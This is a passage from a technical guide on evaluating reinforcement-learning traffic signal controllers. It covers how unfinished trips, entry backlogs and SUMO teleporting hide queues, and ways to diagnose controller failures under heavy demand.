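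Reporting the interval for the slope is therefore more useful than giving only a verdict. An interval from −25 to 55 vehicles an hour rules out rapid growth, but the queue could still grow by 150 vehicles over a three-hour peak. The evaluator can decide in advance how much growth would matter. If the limit is 10 vehicles an hour, a demand passes only when the whole interval lies below 10, fails when all of it lies above 10, and otherwise needs more runs.

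### Travel times that leave out unfinished trips

All these calculations depend on counting every vehicle, but many common measures leave some out. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025), for example, averages travel time only over trips completed during the simulation. This makes little difference in light traffic, but it can completely hide a starved approach.

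Suppose 1,740 vehicles pass a junction in an hour with an average delay of 30 seconds, while 60 more arrive evenly through the hour on a side road that never gets a green light. Those 60 have waited half an hour on average when the run ends. The average delay is 30 seconds over completed trips and 89 seconds over all 1,800 vehicles. Even 89 seconds is too low, because the 60 vehicles are still waiting.

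Some studies count unfinished trips as if they ended when the simulation did. A vehicle that enters one minute before the end then counts as a one-minute trip. *Towards Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control through Spatio-temporal Hypergraphs* (2024) acknowledges that this lowers the average trip time, so it also reports throughput. The Ingolstadt researchers checked the size of the effect by leaving out vehicles due to depart in the last four minutes. GNN-MPC, their controller that plans with queue forecasts from neural networks, had already beaten every baseline, and its lead grew by another 5 to 7 percent.

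They also recorded how long the vehicles still on the road at the end had been waiting. Fixed-time control left 346 vehicles in the network, which had waited 269 seconds on average. The learned controller MPLight left slightly fewer, 328, but these had waited 445 seconds on average. MPLight would have looked better if they had counted only unfinished trips.

By default, SUMO's averages cover only vehicles that have arrived. The option `--tripinfo-output.write-unfinished` adds those still travelling. SUMO's *Statistic Output* describes a `count` field that gives the number of vehicles in each average. If this number is well below the number of vehicles scheduled, the average is incomplete.

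### Queues longer than the road or the detector

If each stopped vehicle takes up 7.5 metres, a 300-metre lane holds 40. When a plot climbs to 40 and stays there, the lane is full and the rest of the queue is outside it, though the queue may look stable on the plot.

Detectors cause the same problem at shorter distances. Many approaches widen into separate turning lanes near the junction, and a controller that measures only those lanes misses vehicles queued behind them. In the Ingolstadt simulations, 41 to 47 percent of the vehicles stopped within 300 metres of the stop line were upstream of the measured lanes, depending on the controller. The count excluded vehicles further back.

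A controller whose reward uses only the measured lanes can improve its score by holding traffic upstream of them, and an evaluator who uses the same detectors will record an improvement. The evaluation should therefore use the simulator's complete data, even if the controller receives only part of it. SUMO's summary output gives the number of vehicles in the whole network moving slower than 0.1 metres per second. SUMO's *Lane or Edge based Traffic Measures* explains how to record traffic for each road or lane, which shows where the queue is.

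### Vehicles that never enter

The Ingolstadt study gives a measured example of a hidden entry backlog. Each run had 4,240 scheduled vehicles. The table shows averages over 25 runs and counts trips completed in the 43 seconds after the hour as finished. "Time on the road" starts when a vehicle enters the network, and "time from schedule" starts when it was due to enter. For vehicles that never got in, "time from schedule" is counted up to the end of the hour.

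| Controller | Finished | Still on the road | Never entered | Time on the road | Time from schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 3,805 | 242 | 193 | 227.0 s | 309.5 s |
| MaxPressure with upstream count | 3,890 | 335 | 15 | 262.5 s | 268.2 s |
| GNN-MPC | 4,008 | 219 | 12 | 228.6 s | 232.8 s |

GNN-MPC and ordinary MaxPressure are tied on time spent on the road, but GNN-MPC is 77 seconds faster when time is counted from each vehicle's scheduled entry. MaxPressure kept 193 vehicles outside the network, which left the roads emptier for those that entered.

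Adding the upstream count to MaxPressure raised time on the road by 35.5 seconds but cut time from schedule by 41.3 seconds, so the two measures even lead to opposite conclusions about whether it helped. The extra count let about 178 more vehicles enter, but only about half of them finished their trips, and the rest added to the traffic. An evaluator needs all three vehicle counts to see this.

In SUMO, a vehicle with no room to enter goes into an insertion queue, and the simulator keeps trying to place it. SUMO's documentation gives a way of including these vehicles in a comparison:

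total time = entered × (trip time + entry delay) + still outside × their delay so far

The trip time and entry delay are averages, so they have to be multiplied by the number of vehicles to get a total. If 1,700 vehicles are on the road or have finished, with an average trip time of 120 seconds and an average entry delay of 40 seconds, and another 200 have waited outside for an average of 300 seconds, the total is 332,000 seconds. That is about 175 seconds for each of the 1,900 vehicles, compared with 120 seconds if only trip time is counted. The calculation needs both `--duration-log.statistics` and the setting for unfinished trips, so that the averages cover every vehicle that entered.

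The names in the output are easy to confuse. In the statistics file, `waiting` is the number of vehicles outside the network and `waitingTime` is the time vehicles spend standing on the road. In the summary file, `meanWaitingTime` is the average delay before entry. `timeLoss` excludes any delay before a vehicle enters, so a reply on the sumo-user mailing list, *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, recommends adding `departDelay` to it. The option `--tripinfo-output.write-undeparted` lists the vehicles that never entered.

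Two settings can alter the backlog itself. With `--max-depart-delay`, SUMO discards vehicles that have waited longer than a chosen time, so the test leaves out the worst-affected drivers. `--max-num-vehicles` limits the number of vehicles on the road and can create a backlog that the signals did not cause. An evaluator should leave both off in a test of capacity.

A backlog may also come from a mistake in the simulation model, such as a wrong lane assignment. TxDOT's *13.6.4 Integrating Unmet Demand into a Microsimulation Model* advises analysts to check the error logs for places where vehicles could not enter, rule out such mistakes, and then extend the roads and the simulated time until the whole queue fits.

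### Jammed vehicles that SUMO moves

SUMO dissolves traffic jams through a feature called teleporting. If a vehicle at the front of a queue stands still for more than 300 seconds, the simulator takes it off the road and puts it on the next road of its route. If there is no room, the vehicle moves along its route invisibly, at the average speed of the traffic there, until a space appears or it reaches the end of its trip.

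Teleporting makes a failing controller look better. A lane that never gets a green would still release about 12 vehicles an hour, because each vehicle that reaches the front waits 300 seconds and then disappears. In a gridlocked network, teleporting can remove the vehicles that are blocking the rest.

The Ingolstadt researchers also tested controllers on an artificial grid with 1,473 vehicles per run. In the scenario with the most severe incident, runs averaged 2 teleports under GNN-MPC, 42 under ordinary MaxPressure, and 117 under IDQN, a learned controller. Fixed-time control had none, although its average travel time was longer than MaxPressure's. The researchers kept teleported vehicles in the averages with their full travel times, but this doesn't correct for the reduced delay to the traffic behind them.

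SUMO turns off teleporting for jams if `--time-to-teleport` is negative, but the simulator's lane-changing model sometimes makes two vehicles block each other permanently, which the controller doesn't cause. The evaluator can therefore start by counting teleports by cause. A "jam" teleport means that the next road had no space, which suggests spillback, while "wrong lane" may point to a fault in the road model. The evaluator can then repeat the suspicious runs with teleporting off to see whether the queue grows. The option `--time-to-teleport.remove` should stay off because it deletes the vehicles. In the summary file, `ended` includes these removals and `arrived` does not, so throughput should be calculated from `arrived`.

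### LightSim's demand test as a vehicle count

A simple balance can reveal missing vehicles even in published results:

vehicles due to enter = finished + on the road + waiting outside + removed

*LightSim* tested a deep Q-network, fixed-time control and MaxPressure at v/c ratios of about 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each run had 720 signal decisions, or one hour at the simulator's default settings. The study does not give the demand in vehicles, so the last column of this table estimates it. The estimate assumes that nearly all vehicles entered under the learned controller at the lowest load, which gives a demand of 4,247 + 17 = 4,264 vehicles. Scaling by the v/c ratios gives about 6,090 at 1.0 and 7,920 at 1.3.

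| v/c ratio | Controller | Served | Final queue | Estimated missing vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Learned | 4,247 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Fixed-time | 4,246 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.7 | MaxPressure | 3,546 | 211 | 510 |
| 1.0 | Learned | 5,998 | 58 | 30 |
| 1.0 | Fixed-time | 5,509 | 158 | 420 |
| 1.0 | MaxPressure | 3,561 | 322 | 2,210 |
| 1.3 | Learned | 5,769 | 180 | 1,970 |
| 1.3 | Fixed-time | 6,070 | 287 | 1,560 |
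| 1.3 | MaxPressure | 3,566 | 323 | 4,030 |

At the highest load, the learned controller has a shorter final queue than fixed-time control, 180 vehicles against 287. *LightSim* scores controllers by the queue on the roads into the junction and concludes that the learned controller is 1.4 times better. But the learned controller served 301 fewer vehicles and, since demand was the same for both, left 301 more unserved. When demand rose from 1.0 to 1.3, its throughput fell by 229, while fixed-time control's rose by 561. Somewhere between those loads, the learned controller went from serving more vehicles than fixed-time control to serving fewer.

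The fixed-time results support the reconstruction. In LightSim's other test of a single junction, 60 percent of the traffic runs north–south, and the fixed plan gives both directions equal green. If traffic was split the same way here, the figures at v/c 1.0 imply that the plan could serve about 3,070 vehicles an hour in each direction. Demand in both directions would exceed that limit at v/c 1.3, so total throughput should be about 6,150, close to the 6,070 reported.

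The missing vehicles were probably outside the network, though a few may have been moving on the road when the run ended. *LightSim* does not explain what happens to new vehicles when the first stretch of road is full. If the simulator holds them outside, they are an entry backlog. If it discards them, they will be missing from every later measurement, and the results of a recovery test would look much too good. Anyone with the software can check which it does by keeping every light red for an hour and comparing the number of vehicles in the simulator with the number scheduled.

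It is also unclear whether the researchers retrained the policy at each load, because they give a training length of 50,000 steps without stating the demand used. If they trained one policy at a lower load, it could have lost throughput because demand exceeded its training range. If they retrained it at v/c 1.3, the cause must be something else, perhaps a reward that ignores vehicles outside. The researchers also don't report the spread across training runs, so the deficit of 301 might be particular to one policy.

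MaxPressure served about 3,550 vehicles at all three loads, which suggests that it was already past its capacity at the lowest load. That fits a version that switches after every 5-second green and so loses half its time to changing phases. Between the two higher loads, its final queue rose only from 322 to 323, although demand rose by about 1,830 vehicles. The roads were probably full, so the nearly constant queue does not show that MaxPressure had stabilised.

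### The minimum set of measures

These records are enough to detect each of the failures described above. The evaluator should keep them for every controller, demand and run.

| What to record | What it reveals | Where to find it in SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles finished, on the road and waiting to enter, every minute, with the scheduled total from the demand file | Growing queues, entry backlog and lost vehicles | Summary output |
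| Queue on each approach at the start of red, including the part beyond the detectors | Cycle failures, spillback and starved approaches | Lane data, or readings taken during the run |
| Vehicles due and vehicles served on each approach | An approach that gets too little green | Demand file and trip records |
| Growth rate with its margin of error, for the network and for each approach | Slow instability | Calculated from the counts above |
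| Average time from scheduled departure, including unfinished trips and vehicles that never entered | Delay missing from averages over completed trips | Statistic output with the settings for unfinished trips |
| Teleports by cause, and vehicles removed | Jams that the simulator has dissolved | Statistic and summary outputs |
| Time after the peak until the total queue returns to its earlier level | Slow or failed recovery | Summary output |

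## Finding out why the learned controller failed

Several faults can make queues grow in the same way. The quickest way to narrow them down is to train a second policy at the demand where the first one failed, keeping everything else the same. If the second policy beats the heuristic there, the first one failed because the load was unfamiliar. If it doesn't, the cause may be a shortage of capacity, the design of the policy or the difficulty of learning in congestion.

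### The retraining test

The second policy needs the same inputs, actions, reward and number of training steps as the first. The baseline should be the heuristic, retuned for the failing demand. It also helps to train a few more policies at the original demand and test them at the failing one. If most of them perform well there, the first policy was an unlucky result of training.

Retraining may only partly restore performance. Ceton's policies improved in heavy traffic after retraining but still performed worse than a version of MaxPressure.

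If retraining doesn't restore the advantage, three more steps help to locate the problem:

1. Check whether the policy's permitted actions can serve the demand at all.
2. Train the same neural network to copy a heuristic that serves the demand.
3. Continue reinforcement learning from that copy.

Step 1 is to calculate how much green time the demand requires. At the example junction, demands of 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour require a cycle of at least 69 seconds, with about 36 seconds of green for the main road. A policy that alternates between the two phases and cannot hold a green for more than 30 seconds will fail at this demand no matter how long it is trained.

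If the copy in step 2 lets queues grow, it probably lacks an input that the heuristic uses, such as the queue beyond the detectors. The examples have to include long queues, because small copying errors lead to queues that never occur under the heuristic. If the copy works but training from random settings does not, the design is adequate and the problem is in the learning.

Step 3 tests the learning signal. If further training makes a good copy worse, then probably either the reward favors worse control or random variation is obscuring the signal.

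In queueing problems, the policy that training starts from matters a good deal. Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended PPO to networks with unlimited queues and showed that small enough changes to a stable policy can improve its long-run average. This result doesn't cover unstable policies, which have no finite average to improve. Starting from stable policies and using several noise-reduction techniques, their PPO produced controllers that beat the best existing rules in light and heavy traffic.

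If retraining in heavier traffic restores the controller's advantage, the training demand mattered, but this result doesn't show how. The retrained policy was exposed to longer queues, and it may also have learned to hold greens for longer. To separate these explanations, the evaluator has to examine the frozen policy that failed. More than one of the following causes may be present.

### Queues outside the trained range

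A policy's response to queues longer than any in training is untested. If the longest training queue was 30 vehicles, the response to a queue of 200 depends on how the neural network happens to extrapolate.

*Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) studied this in small systems where a server chooses which queue to work on. The controller learned during one endless run that was never reset to empty queues, and queue lengths could grow from about 10 to 10,000. The researchers tried compressing the inputs so that the values for long queues would be closer to those the controller had already seen. The table shows how three such formulas transform a queue of q vehicles.

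| Vehicles waiting | √(q + 1) − 1 | ln(q + 1) | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−q)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.99995 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.00000 |
| 400 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 1.00000 |

The last formula, a sigmoid, keeps every input within a familiar range, but it maps 40 and 400 vehicles to practically the same value. A detector that covers only 40 vehicles has the same effect. In both cases, the policy cannot give priority to the longer of two very long queues.

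Pavse and colleagues found that compressing the inputs improved results considerably when they also changed the reward. With the original reward, compression did not stabilise the system. Unfamiliar inputs were therefore only part of the problem.

The simplest check is to log every input during training and during the failed run. The evaluator counts the decisions that involved a value above the training maximum and those that involved a value stuck at its cap. If the queue was growing steadily before any input left the training range, something else started the failure, and the unfamiliar values are a consequence of it.

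Another check is to hold all the other inputs fixed, lengthen one queue step by step, and record the probability that the policy gives it a green light. *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2025) calls a policy switch-type if it keeps choosing a queue when that queue grows and nothing else changes. Many good rules have this property, including MaxWeight, which resembles MaxPressure but ignores the queues downstream.

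Researchers trained an ordinary neural network on five systems with four queues and one server, then tested it on 95 others with different arrival and service rates. MaxWeight could stabilise all of them, because they had discarded any system in which MaxWeight's average queue was very long. In 19 of the 95, the network's average cost was more than five times MaxWeight's. A second network, built so that lengthening a queue never lowers its chance of service, had no such failures, and its average cost was 13 percent below MaxWeight's.

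When Wigmore and colleagues trained and tested the two designs on a single system, they performed equally well, so most of the difference came from unfamiliar conditions. However, the ordinary network trained on five systems also failed on one of those five. The new systems differed in their mix of arrival and service rates as well as in load, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of higher demand.

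A few violations of the switch-type rule may be sensible at a traffic signal, since changing phase takes time. But if a policy follows the rule for queues of up to 30 vehicles and often breaks it for longer ones, it is probably extrapolating badly.

The evaluator can also replace every input above the training maximum with that maximum and run the frozen policy again. If the queues stop growing, the extreme values caused the failure. If they keep growing, the test is inconclusive, because the replacement also removes the differences between long queues from the policy's inputs.

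### Bad decisions that lead to worse ones

A controller's decisions affect the queues it faces next. One poor choice lengthens a queue, the longer queue is less like those in training, and the next choice may be worse. A policy can therefore handle a given level of demand for hours before it loses control of the queues.

Suppose a policy at the example junction runs a 90-second cycle when fewer than 40 vehicles are left over at the end of a cycle, and a 60-second cycle otherwise. With arrivals of 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour, the 90-second cycle can serve 64 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so a small leftover queue clears, but the 60-second cycle serves 42 fewer than arrive. Random arrivals eventually push the queue past 40, after about four hours on average by a standard approximation, and it then tends to grow. This policy would probably pass a one-hour test that began with empty roads.

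The evaluator detects the pattern by plotting the average change in the queue over a cycle against its length at the start of the cycle. Under this policy, short leftover queues shrink and long ones grow. If the policy simply lacked capacity, every queue long enough to use all the green time would grow on average.

Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, provide the theory for a further check. Their controllers use a learned policy while the total queue is below a threshold and MaxPressure above it. They prove that the average queue stays finite at any load strictly within capacity. The result holds for almost any learned policy, as long as at least one server works on a non-empty queue whenever jobs are waiting.

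An evaluator can put the same guard around the frozen policy. If the heuristic can serve the demand, bounded queues are expected, and the share of time the heuristic spends in control is more informative. With a guard at 40 vehicles and a heuristic that runs the 90-second cycle, the policy just described would leave the heuristic in control about 4 percent of the time. This low share points to bad handling of long queues. If the policy instead ran the 60-second cycle at every queue length, the share would be about 40 percent, because the heuristic would have to keep clearing the queue that the policy built up. A share that high points to a fault at all queue lengths.

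Pavse and colleagues recorded a runaway of this kind in a system with two queues. After 100,000 steps under ordinary PPO, the total queue had grown so long that it no longer fell to 20 jobs or fewer. Under their modified method, it was at or below that level with a probability of 0.95. About 40 percent of ordinary PPO's decisions sent the server to an empty queue, so the growth may have begun with wasted service rather than unfamiliar inputs.

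### A reward that leaves something out

A policy can earn a high reward and still serve traffic badly. A reward summed over all vehicles gives little weight to movements with light traffic, and a reward based on short-range detectors leaves out any part of the queue beyond their range.

To test whether the reward caused the failure, the evaluator can use the learned controller's reward function to score both it and the heuristic on the same traffic, at the demand where the learned controller fails. If the learned controller earns the higher reward but causes the longer delay, the reward is at fault. If the heuristic earns more, training has failed to find a policy that earns a higher reward, and the evaluator should look for a cause other than the reward.

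The reward may also give too little weight to the long run. Many algorithms multiply a reward that comes n decisions later by a discount factor raised to the power n. With a decision every 17 seconds, a queue two hours from now counts for 1.4 percent of its length if the factor is 0.99, and 43 percent if it is 0.998. Short training episodes cause a similar problem, because a one-hour episode contains no penalty for a queue that takes three hours to become serious.

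To test whether the time horizon is too short, the evaluator adds up each controller's rewards twice, once with the training discount and episode length and once without a discount over a long run. If the learned controller scores higher than the baseline on the first total and lower on the second, the horizon is too short.

A reward can have the right goal but still give weak guidance. Pavse and colleagues used no discounting and set the cost to the total queue length, yet ordinary PPO was unstable in all six of their main queueing tests. They blame the system's randomness. A good decision can look bad if the server chooses the right queue but doesn't finish the job before a new one arrives. The server may also choose an empty queue when nothing arrives, so the mistake looks harmless.

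They measured how strongly the algorithm discouraged serving an empty queue at the start of training. On a scale where a higher score means stronger discouragement, the original cost gave 0.09. They then added a second term to the cost:

new cost = total queue + increase in the sum of the squared queues

The score rose to 0.25. The new term penalises queue growth directly, and more heavily when the queue is already long. Pavse and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the term leaves the best policy unchanged. With terms of this kind and compressed inputs, PPO matched or beat MaxWeight in four of the six tests, though every method was unstable in one test with a very high load. If retraining a failed signal controller with the same change fixes it, the original reward probably had the right goal but was too noisy to learn from.

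Limits on the reward can also remove information. If traffic were so heavy that Alsaqabi's reward stayed at its lower limit whatever the signal did, the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. The evaluator should count how often the reward reaches this limit at the failing demand.

### Green time lost to switching and empty approaches

The clearest experiments on wasted service come from other queueing networks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *QGym*, compared learned and rule-based controllers on 20 problems modelled on factories, call centres, data switches and a hospital. In each problem, the controller assigns servers to queues. The researchers trained three versions of PPO under the same conditions:

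- an unmodified version that started from random settings
- a version that started by copying a rule similar to MaxWeight
- a work-conserving version, which never assigns a server to an empty queue while a queue it could serve has jobs waiting

The table gives the average number of jobs in four of the networks. In the re-entrant lines, jobs pass through the same servers more than once.

| Network | Best heuristic | Unmodified PPO | PPO started from a copied rule | Work-conserving PPO |
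|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross, 2 servers | 15.3 | 8,600 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| Re-entrant line, 5 servers | 49.8 | 27,000 | 135.2 | 38.7 |
| Re-entrant line, 10 servers | 80.1 | 160,000 | 3,809 | 83.1 |
| Hospital, 497 beds | 440 | 24,000 | 25,000 | 23,000 |

Unmodified PPO did not stabilise the network in any of the 20 problems. The work-conserving version, which makes only a tiny change, was stable in nearly all of them. The neural network still gives each queue a probability of service, but the program then sets the probability of every empty queue to zero and scales up the others. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first queue is empty, they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

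Preventing a policy from serving empty queues can have a large effect. For example, suppose a server can handle 100 jobs an hour, and 60 an hour arrive at queue A and 20 at queue B. A policy that tosses a coin gives each queue 50 services an hour. Queue A grows by 10 jobs an hour, while 30 services an hour are wasted on queue B when it is empty. If the server never serves an empty queue, B uses only 20 services and leaves 80 for A. Both queues are then stable, even though the policy still tosses a coin whenever both have jobs.

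The repair identifies the cause because it changes only one thing and keeps the reward, the training algorithm and the amount of training the same. A simpler algorithm, A2C, gave similar results with the same repair on most of the networks, so the choice of algorithm was not decisive.

*Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (Che, Dong and Namkoong, 2024), which shares three authors with QGym, provides stronger evidence. It applied the repair to a re-entrant line with six queues. Before any training, a work-conserving policy with random settings kept the network stable and performed about as well as a standard priority rule. Unmodified PPO had an average queue of around 1,000 jobs and did not improve with training. Better learning can't explain the stability, since the repair worked without any learning.

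In the hospital, however, wasted service on empty queues was not the main fault, because work-conserving PPO still had about 23,000 patients in the system, compared with 440 under the best heuristics. Chen and colleagues suggest that PPO needs too much data to learn in large networks. Another possibility is that the policy kept beds busy with the wrong patients, since each ward mainly serves one or two specialties. Che and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding service to empty queues does not always guarantee stability.

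Keeping queues stable is also easier than beating a good heuristic. Chen and colleagues report that work-conserving PPO won 77 percent of its pairwise comparisons but beat the best heuristic's average in only 4 of the 20 problems. The heuristic results are uncertain too. On what appears to be the same six-queue network with highly variable service times, MaxWeight averages 22.4 jobs in QGym and 39.2 in the study by Che and colleagues, while work-conserving PPO averages 29.9 in both. The learned controller therefore does worse than MaxWeight in QGym but better in the other study. This discrepancy is too small to affect the stability result, where the queues differ by a factor of hundreds.

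At a junction, the equivalent waste is giving green to an approach where nobody is waiting or whose exit road is full. Phase changes also use up time. The evaluator can divide the whole hour into green time with vehicles crossing, green time without, and phase changes. At 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour, the example junction needs 3,079 seconds of fully used green an hour, which leaves 521 seconds for phase changes and unused green. A 75-second cycle uses 480 of those seconds for phase changes, so it just meets the demand. If it also gives 2 seconds of green per cycle to an empty approach, the time lost rises to 576 seconds and the queue grows by 29 vehicles an hour.

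The evaluator can then apply the repairs to the frozen policy one at a time. In one run, the evaluator overrides any green for an empty approach while vehicles wait elsewhere. In another, the evaluator imposes a longer minimum green. If either change stabilises the queue, the waste it removes was what caused the failure.

The first repair is less reliable at a signal than in QGym, where servers lose no time switching between queues. A signal that leaves an empty approach to release a single car elsewhere may lose more time than it saves, and a group of vehicles may be about to reach the empty approach. If the override makes the controller switch more often, the extra time lost to switching can cancel out the green time saved on empty approaches. The evaluator should therefore repeat the accounting after each repair.

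### When every approach is full

On very crowded roads, the choice of signal phase may hardly affect traffic. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning* (Laval and Zhou, 2019) found this in a simplified grid of streets that wrapped around at the edges. No vehicle entered or left, so the researchers could fix the share of road space that vehicles occupied. Drivers were equally likely to turn left, turn right or go straight. The benchmark gave green to the direction with the longest queue.

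About 15 percent of policies with random settings matched the benchmark overall. Once vehicles filled more than about 75 percent of the road space, every policy matched it, even those that did badly in lighter traffic. Laval and Zhou explain this with a deliberately bad rule that always gives the green to the shortest queue. In light traffic that queue is often empty, so the green is wasted. On crowded roads even the shortest queue has vehicles ready to go, and the space on the roads ahead limits how many can leave.

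The algorithm has to compare decisions, so learning is difficult when they have nearly the same result. Policies trained at 75 percent occupancy or more performed poorly at every traffic level where control still mattered, while policies trained in free-flowing traffic worked at all levels.

The researchers trained the same neural network to serve the full direction, using just two examples, each with one direction full and the other empty. The resulting policy performed better than the benchmark, so the network's design did not cause the failure. The policy got worse when they continued with reinforcement learning on congested roads, which is the retraining test's case of a working copy spoiled by further learning.

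A later paper by Laval and Zhou (2020), *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, extended the result to grids with other block lengths and turning rates. It compared the longest-queue rule with signals that chose at random. In extreme congestion, the two produced the same flow on every grid. Policies trained at 70 percent occupancy or more drifted towards serving the shortest queue, and the algorithm's corrections shrank towards zero. Laval and Zhou could not explain why the policies moved towards this rule, which was the worst, instead of a random one. They obtained consistent results in SUMO on a grid of 81 junctions.

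On grids where few drivers turned, some learned policies beat the longest-queue rule in congestion by keeping some streets green permanently and others red. This raised average flow, but drivers on the red streets never moved. The reward was also incomplete, because it counted only flow.

Laval and Zhou suggested that this loss of influence might explain why reinforcement learning has had limited success at traffic signals, and that possibly no method published by then could learn sensible policies once congestion appeared. Later results don't support so broad a claim. Song and colleagues trained policies at a demand close to MaxPressure's limit, and those policies were stable over a larger region of demand than MaxPressure was.

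The two findings are compatible because demand can be near capacity while the roads are much less than three-quarters full. A 700-metre lane has room for about 93 stopped vehicles, so it is three-quarters full at 70. If 700 vehicles an hour use the lane and each takes 90 seconds to get through, it holds about 18 at a time. A stable controller near capacity therefore works with mostly empty roads, where the choice of phase still matters a great deal. A bad policy may fill the roads for a while early in training, but Song and colleagues' policies evidently recovered from any such period.

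The grid experiments also leave out features that make control matter more in congestion. Drivers who found their exit blocked could choose another, which prevents the worst gridlock. The 2020 model had no lost time when signals changed, so switching often had no direct penalty. In Gregoire and colleagues' simulations, the capacity-aware rule clearly outperformed ordinary MaxPressure at the highest demand. Laval and Zhou's advice to train only in free-flowing traffic is therefore doubtful for ordinary signals, as the gains from Ceton's retraining also suggest.

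Learning near capacity is still hard, for a different reason. Che and colleagues analysed a single queue and a common method of estimating which way to adjust a policy. The variance of the estimate grows in proportion to:

1 ÷ [run length × (1 − load)⁴]

When load rises from 90 to 99 percent of capacity, the variance grows 10,000-fold and the quantity being estimated grows about tenfold, so runs must be about 100 times as long to keep the same relative precision. More data helps at these loads because the decisions still matter, but it stops helping once the roads are full and every decision has the same result.

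To tell the two apart, the evaluator can save the simulation state at several moments during the failed run. From each saved state, the evaluator then starts several short runs with identical arrivals, trying different phases or replacing the policy with random signals or the heuristic. If all of these runs serve about the same number of vehicles, control no longer makes a difference at that point. If the heuristic serves clearly more, good decisions were still available, and longer training runs may help the policy find them.

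If the heuristic serves the same demand from empty roads, the choice of controller matters at that stage, so loss of influence cannot have started the failure. Loss of influence can still explain why the learned controller does not recover afterwards, or why a policy retrained at that demand learns nothing useful. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison from states saved before the roads filled up, when the original fault was still affecting traffic.

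## Extending the safe range or handing control to a heuristic

An operator who has found a learned controller's load limit can retrain it on a wider range of traffic, restrict which decisions are learned, or let a heuristic take over when queues grow. Retraining is the easiest to apply but has no guarantee. The other two have proofs of stability, but these assume conditions that a congested street may not meet.

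### Training on the worst demand mixtures

Training on several demand patterns helped Kwesiga and colleagues' controller keep most of its advantage on an unfamiliar pattern. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, from July 2026, goes further and concentrates training on the patterns that the controllers handle worst. A second neural network finds these patterns, in three stages:

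1. The signal controllers train for a million steps on 11 demand patterns, each lasting ten minutes, in a fixed order.
2. The researchers freeze the controllers. Over 500 simulations, the second network learns which mixtures of the patterns cause the most waiting.
3. Both train together for 1,000 simulations. Every ten minutes, the second network receives the average speed and density of traffic around each junction and sets the next mixture.

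The second network keeps learning in the third stage because the hardest pattern changes as the controllers improve.

The researchers tried four learning algorithms on a grid of 25 junctions and on a model of central Monaco with 30 signals. Each test held one pattern for an hour. The table gives the number of queued vehicles before and after the robust training.

| Network and algorithm | Average, before | Average, after | Worst pattern, before | Worst pattern, after |
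|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO | 95 | 17 | 250 | 34 |
| Grid, actor-critic | 115 | 109 | 220 | 180 |
| Grid, actor-critic with neighbours' policies | 113 | 95 | 203 | 149 |
| Grid, linear Q-learning | 160 | 104 | 351 | 280 |
| Monaco, PPO | 64 | 16 | 215 | 55 |
| Monaco, actor-critic | 55 | 16 | 203 | 55 |
| Monaco, actor-critic with neighbours' policies | 19 | 14 | 49 | 47 |
| Monaco, linear Q-learning | 124 | 26 | 315 | 81 |

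Every controller improved, but by very different amounts. All four algorithms also did better on a twelfth pattern not used in training. In Monaco, this pattern was the real demand from the dataset that set the training patterns' total volume, so the test probably changed where the traffic went but not how much there was.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing hard mixtures and how much from longer training. The third stage added 1.32 million steps to the original million, if one step is one 5-second signal decision. The researchers leave for future work a comparison with ordinary controllers trained for longer.

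The peaks could also last longer in the third stage. In the first stage no pattern lasted more than ten minutes, but the tests lasted an hour. In the third stage the second network could keep a hard mixture going for a whole 110-minute simulation. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer peaks, which an engineer could add to training without a second network. The study included no heuristic, so it doesn't show whether the retrained controllers would beat MaxPressure.

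The way the method mixes patterns limits what it can protect against:

mixed demand = w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + … + w₁₁ × pattern 11

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. On the grid, each pattern has a total of about 3,000 vehicles an hour, so every mixture does too. An equal mixture of a north–south and an east–west pattern, each with 2,000 vehicles an hour in its main direction, has about 1,000 in each direction, plus background traffic. The training covers shifts in direction but never a higher total, so it gives no assurance at 3,600 vehicles an hour, or for a turning movement that is light in all 11 patterns. Even among the mixtures it covers, good test results do not prove that every mixture is safe.

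Adding heavier patterns would extend the range, but the second network is rewarded for longer waiting times. If the patterns at the example junction included one with 1,200 and 750 vehicles an hour, the network would soon learn to choose it nearly all the time, because queues grow at that demand under any signal plan. Training would then concentrate on heavy congestion, where Laval and Zhou's policies learned badly.

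Researchers can avoid this by including only patterns that a well-tuned heuristic can serve, such as 1,000 and 625. At a single junction, the signal can also serve any mixture of these patterns by dividing its time between the corresponding plans in the same proportions.

### Rewarding the policy for stability

Another option is to keep the traffic the same and change the reward. Pavse and colleagues' method, STOP ("stability and optimality"), combines compressed inputs with a penalty for queue growth. Unlike Dai and Gluzman's method, it starts from random settings and doesn't need a stable policy.

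The penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because the increases cancel over time. If L is the sum of the squared queues, the penalties over a run add up to:

(L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + … + (final L − previous L) = final L − L₁

If a policy keeps L bounded on average, this total divided by the length of the run approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the penalty doesn't change the policy's long-run score. The proof concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, or even a stable one.

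The penalty also needs tuning. Pavse and colleagues tried raising the queue lengths to powers from 1 to 5. Low powers did too little to discourage growth, and high powers made the penalty so variable that learning suffered. The third power did reasonably well in all the queueing tests. They also report that their method succeeded where ordinary PPO failed at a junction simulated in SUMO with medium to very heavy traffic, but they did not include a heuristic in that comparison.

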